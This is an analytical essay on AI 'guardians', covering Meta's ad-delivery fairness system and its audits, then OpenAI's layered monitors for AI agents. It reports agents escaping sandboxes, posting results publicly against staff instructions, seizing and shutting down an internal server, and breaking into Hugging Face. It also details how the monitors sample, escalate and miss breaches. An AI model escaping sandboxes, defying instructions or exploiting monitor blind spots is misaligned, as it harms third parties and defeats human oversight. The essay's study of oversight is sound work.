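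5. To help the ad, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid. In one version it also lowers the bid when the controller decides against helping.
6. The new impressions change the counts, and the process repeats.

The comparison in step 3 uses a simple formula:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the eligible shares are 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, while the delivered shares are 70%, 8%, 12% and 10%. The differences are 10, 7, 3 and 0 points, which add up to 20. The variance is half of that, 10%, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move to other groups to remove it.

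In a two-week live test, the version that could both raise and lower bids reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%. The reduction was 76% for sex and 54% for race.

The controller never receives a user's race, but during training Meta rewarded it when extra impressions went to an under-served group. It can succeed only if the summary of a user's activity contains clues to the user's race, so Meta is in effect using proxies for race to correct a racial disparity. The Etzionis' bank could not have adopted this remedy because it had banned proxies.

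### Targets, results and who checked them

The settlement required Meta to keep a certain proportion of housing ads within a variance of 10%, and a smaller proportion within 5%. The required proportions rose in stages. The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department accepted. The table combines results for ads with at least 300 impressions from Guidehouse's first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), and its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

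| Variance | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, within 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, within 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly in both periods, but the match is limited evidence because Guidehouse calculated its results from totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse also invented a set of users and ads, had Meta process them, and compared the output with its own calculations. This tested Meta's method but couldn't confirm that Meta's totals described what real users had seen.

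The invented data did help test whether Meta's privacy noise made its results look better than they were. In Guidehouse's first test, the noise made them look worse. Without it, 54.2% of the invented ads had a variance within 5%, and with it only 32.9% did. But the noise also makes the figure for any single ad unreliable. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.

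Outside researchers have since tested the system on real users. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without it. They used ads unrelated to housing, such as ads for golf and a hair product, and switched the system on by labelling them as housing ads. They ran 36 paired comparisons, half for race and half for sex. In all 18 race comparisons, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares by averaging across the ads that ran with the system on, which probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is.

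But with the system on, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and in most of the comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. Imana and colleagues then split the budget equally between four groups and ran a separate campaign for each. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss of reach seems to come from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

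The court's oversight and the compliance reviews were due to run through 27 June 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. Unless the parties extended that period, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to it.

### Whether Meta's system is a guardian

Meta's system does what the Etzionis ask of a guardian, and in their vocabulary it is a monitor. It runs alongside the software that delivers the ads, measures how far delivery has drifted, and corrects it. It is not "strong" in their sense, because it adjusts one term in a bid and the auction still determines the winner.

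The system would be no use as an interrogator, because it responds in the same way whether a disparity comes from users' clicks, an advertiser's choices or a decision by Meta's engineers. This makes disparities easier to correct, since nobody has to find the cause first, but a court would learn nothing about intent from the system.

The system is also less independent than the supervisors and accountants in the Etzionis' analogy. Meta built it, runs it, and supplies the numbers others use to judge it. Part of it is as opaque as the software it corrects, because the controller consists of neural networks and Meta does not tell advertisers how it has changed their bids. The measurement, however, is simple enough for a person to check with a calculator. Guidehouse's human reviewers acted as the auditor but lacked access to Meta's internal data, and an AI auditor without that access would have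 had the same problem.

### New instruments or new laws

In *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis claim that keeping order among smart machines will take "new instruments much more than new laws". The Meta case partly supports them. The government relied on the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and the new part was the system Meta built to comply with it. But Meta built that system because the housing department had investigated the company, the Justice Department had sued and a court had approved the settlement. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had always been a question "of will" rather than feasibility.

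In *Eyes on AI* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2017), a reply to the Etzionis, a scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale's bioethics centre objects that they make AI seem to need very little regulation. The scholar expects governance to rely increasingly on industry standards and engineering, because existing government approaches are inadequate, but says there must also be an enforcement regime to make sure companies act responsibly.

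Meta's conduct offers a small test of this. The settlement covered only housing ads, but *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that Meta would extend the system to job and credit ads, for which no court set targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. Without the system, 60–65% of the users who saw the ad were Black. With the housing label, the figure fell to 43–44%, close to the estimated 42% Black share of the eligible audience. With the job and credit labels, it was 55–60%. The system seems to have done much less where nobody enforced a target. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one ad and three audiences, but it favours the reply over the Etzionis.

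The Etzionis concede part of the point later in *Keeping AI Legal*, when they ask governments to legally require guardians for AI surveillance programs. The same reasoning would apply to their bank, which has little reason to look for discrimination in its lending unless it expects someone to sue.

Enforcement also depends on what officials choose to measure. Meta's targets count impressions rather than people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets also give every ad above the minimum size equal weight, so Meta could have met the 81% target for race on larger ads while leaving the biggest 19% uncorrected. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, Imana and colleagues found the biggest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. They do not claim that Meta exploited either gap. They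 recommend that future settlements count the people an ad reaches and set separate targets for large and small campaigns.

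## AI agents watched by other models, and who guards the guardians

OpenAI now uses AI models to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. These monitors are closer to what the Etzionis had in mind than Meta's ad system is, because they have to read what another AI system is doing and judge whether anyone authorized it.

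An episode in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows why the company wanted other models to watch its agents. Staff told an experimental model to post its results on a programming benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It first spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point.

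OpenAI's existing controls mostly examined one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can end in something the user would not have approved. The company paused the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

### What the monitors see, and when they call a person

The monitors read an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. The Etzionis, who complained that AI programs keep no record of their steps, would presumably have welcomed this record. But it can be incomplete. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed no sign of their bias in their written reasoning.

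By October 2026 OpenAI had arranged its internal monitoring in four layers, which it outlines in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how the first three work:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI accepts false alarms here to avoid misses, and sends on a random 5% of what the probes pass.
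2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Some of the most sensitive work skips the probes and comes straight to this layer.
3. An investigative agent looks into whatever the reviewer flags. It can check what a test was for, read the agent's earlier transcripts and run code to examine the evidence.

If a further automated investigation finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. That is surely far cheaper than paying people to read everything, as the Etzionis predicted, but it is enough to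 tempt a company to monitor less.

OpenAI also monitors agents that outside customers run. According to its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor works asynchronously, so the agent carries on while the monitor checks its activity. A harmful action may therefore be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo the action. Codex, the company's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reviews requests to use tools that need special permission before Codex uses them. The second model either blocks a risky action or refers it to the user.

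Monitoring can fail against capable models. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects the difficulty to grow.

### An alarm that people dismissed

In July 2026, agents escaped the sandbox where OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit security flaws and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them with the test. According to the incident report OpenAI published in August, a security tool had alerted staff to suspicious scanning of the internal network on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The staff traced the scanning to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

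On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server and shut it down. OpenAI resumed the tests two days later, and between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

The tool that raised the June alarm was an ordinary security program, but it did what a monitor should do. The mistake came afterwards, when people who could have stopped the test decided to let it run. Their decision is understandable, since agents taking a hacking test will often look suspicious. It is still awkward for the Etzionis' proposal, which makes people the final safeguard. The 30-minute rule seems a sensible response because staff now need a good reason to let the activity continue.

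OpenAI later replayed the recorded incident with its new monitors in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI expanded the system in response to that incident. A live case from September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the open internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Still, this is a single case, and the account comes from OpenAI.

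AI has done less well as an interrogator. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) quotes Greenblatt, an outside investigator, who found AI analysis of the incident often wrong, overconfident or "really hard to understand".

### Whether a guardian can be a circuit breaker

The Etzionis' comparison with a household circuit breaker, which trips on one measurable quantity, fits some monitoring of AI agents. For example, a program can cut off any agent that contacts an address outside an approved list.

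Legal limits are seldom that clear. Suppose an agent deletes a company's old emails to save space. This is routine, unless someone has sued the company and it has a duty to preserve the emails. The command is identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the command cannot tell them apart. The GitHub episode was similar. Programmers submit code there all day, and this submission was a breach only because of an earlier instruction. A guardian for such cases has to understand the situation, as a junior lawyer would, so a simple automatic cutoff is not enough.

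A guardian model will also make mistakes, and when breaches are rare, even a small error rate causes trouble. In a hypothetical case, agents perform 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are breaches. The guardian catches 90% of the breaches and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other actions.

- It catches 90 breaches and misses 10.
- It raises 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms.
- Of its 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, which is just under 0.9%.

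A person who checked every alarm would go through about 112 for each real breach. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 840 hours. The Etzionis wanted AI to oversee AI because people could not keep up, but this guardian would still leave people with far too many alarms to check.

A second guardian that examines only the alarms would leave people far fewer to review. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, people would receive 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, which they could review in two days. However, the two guardians together would miss 19 breaches instead of 10.

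OpenAI's layers follow roughly this logic, which explains why the company also forwards a random 5% of what the probes clear. In the example, a 5% sample of the actions that raised no alarm would have only a 40% chance of including any of the 10 missed breaches. Over a longer period, though, such samples would let OpenAI estimate how much its first layer misses.

### What the Etzionis say about guarding the guardians

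In several papers, the Etzionis raise the old question of who will guard the guardians. They write in *Keeping AI Legal* that they have "no new answer" to a question that "has never been answered well". They do offer several partial answers.

The Etzionis argue in Issues in Science and Technology that guardians differ in purpose from the systems they watch. People build operational AI to get work done efficiently, but build guardians only to oversee. The Etzionis also claim that guardians have no interests of their own. A guardian with no stake in the work has less reason to cut corners than a supervisor whose bonus depends on output, but it can still be wrong. Agents also don't need ambitions of their own to misbehave. Those that broke into Hugging Face did so in pursuit of a test that OpenAI had set them.

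Another answer is that guardian programs would develop reputations for being more or less trustworthy, as human auditors do, and people who wanted oversight would avoid the bad ones. This works only if customers find out about failures. A false alarm annoys the user at once, while a miss may never be discovered, so a guardian could earn a good reputation by rarely raising alarms. Some customers might also prefer a less reliable guardian, such as a bank that would rather not discover discrimination in its lending.

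*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* gives people the final say over both operational systems and guardians, with an off switch as the last resort, on the ground that those who build and use the technology are responsible for it. This seems to contradict the Etzionis' view that users should not be able to override a guardian at will. They address the conflict in a footnote to *Keeping AI Legal*, writing that a car's monitor applies as long as a person drives the car, but that the person can escape it by letting the car idle or no longer using it. People may therefore stop a machine but not run it without its guardian.

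The Etzionis don't keep to this distinction. In 2017 they gave two examples of people shutting systems down. Switching off autonomous weapons when the enemy surrenders fits the footnote, but letting a driverless car speed because a passenger is seriously ill does not, since the car keeps running while someone overrides its monitor.

OpenAI has built both versions. Its staff could resume a session after what they judged to be a false alarm, which is an override. Outside developers have no general way to resume a conversation the monitor has stopped, which is closer to the footnote. False alarms do more harm under the stricter version, since someone may lose hours of legitimate work.

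An off switch is also a less reliable safeguard for an agent than for a car. A parked car is usually safe, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. At the time of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was still some way from having the "readily locatable" switch the Etzionis asked for. In its report, OpenAI lists tools for quickly halting tests across the company among the things it was developing after the incident.

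### Would a third layer help?

The Etzionis also suggest adding a third layer of AI to oversee the guardians, as the auditing business oversees its own members. Whether this works depends on how often the layers make the same mistakes.

Suppose the first guardian misses 10% of breaches, and another guardian rechecks everything the first one passed. If the second also misses 10%, and its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first, then

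0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

and only 1% of breaches get past both. But the breaches that the first guardian missed are probably the difficult ones. If the second guardian misses half of them, the figure is

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05,

or 5%, five times as many. A second guardian that was an exact copy of the first, looking at the same evidence, would catch nothing new. Either way the false alarms accumulate. With independent errors, the two guardians in the earlier example would raise nearly 20,000 of them.

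In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found evidence that AI models share mistakes. They measured how often language models give the same wrong answers, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Because the research used general test questions, it doesn't establish whether the right figure for guardians is 1%, 5% or something worse. It does suggest that a developer who uses its own models to watch its own models should not count on the 1%.

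The obvious remedy is to make the layers different, for instance by using a model from another company or giving each layer different evidence. OpenAI's probes may help because they examine a model's internal activity rather than its text. The best third layer might be a person who reads a random sample, because a person would probably share fewer of the models' mistakes than another model would.

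### Three other answers

Caleb Watney, a technology policy associate at the R Street Institute, a think tank, would rather make the guardians' inputs and functions public, so that "everyone watches the watcher", as he puts it in R Street Institute's *Experts*. Outsiders can find problems a company overlooks, as Austin's school district did with Waymo's cars. But if a guardian is a trained model, publishing its code won't make it understandable. Meta's engineers published the design of their ad system, and researchers still had to buy ads to find out how well it worked. Publishing a guardian's inputs may be more useful, though if it oversees an agent, they could include a customer's private files.

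In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and his colleagues take up the idea of an overseer without interests of its own. The Etzionis think machines lack goals of their own, but Bengio and his colleagues fear that training can give a model goals nobody intended, so they propose to design a system without goals. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and attach probabilities to its answers, but it would not act in the world. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

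This would return to the idea of a circuit breaker, because the guardrail trips when a single number crosses a threshold. That number would be an estimate of harm rather than a measurement. Someone would also have to choose the threshold, and lowering it would catch more harmful actions but raise more false alarms. The proposal is still a research programme, and the hard part, estimating harm reliably in unfamiliar situations, has not yet been done.

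In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. They worry about the "AI henchman", an agent so loyal that it will commit crimes for its principal. A law-following agent would have its constraints built in, like Weld and Etzioni's planner of 1994. This has a clear advantage over an asynchronous monitor because if the agent refuses to delete the emails, no one has to restore them.

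Somebody must still check that the agent obeys, and a smaller share of the guardian's alarms will be real as agents commit fewer breaches. Suppose law-following design cuts the breaches in the earlier example from 100 to 10. The same guardian would catch nine of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. People who see that many false alarms will be inclined to dismiss the next one.

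### Who appoints the overseer

These designs leave open who chooses the guardian and who decides what happens when it raises an alarm. OpenAI mostly makes these decisions itself. It builds the monitors, sets their thresholds and employs the people they alert. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also worked with outside research groups METR and Redwood Research on a separate assessment of how the agents had behaved.

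The Etzionis would give authority to whoever is responsible. Ann Skeet, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, agrees about the responsibility. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, she says that a person and their company will ultimately answer for an AI system's failures. But the company also pays for the monitoring and loses time whenever it pauses a model, while much of the harm from a failure it misses may fall on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face. This is a familiar reason for requiring audits by law.

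Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028. These audits are a third layer, made up of people. An audit comes too late to stop an agent while it is misbehaving, but it could examine things that monitors don't decide, such as which agents a developer doesn't monitor and how often its staff dismiss alarms that turn out to be real. To do this, auditors would need better access to a developer's records than Guidehouse had to Meta's.
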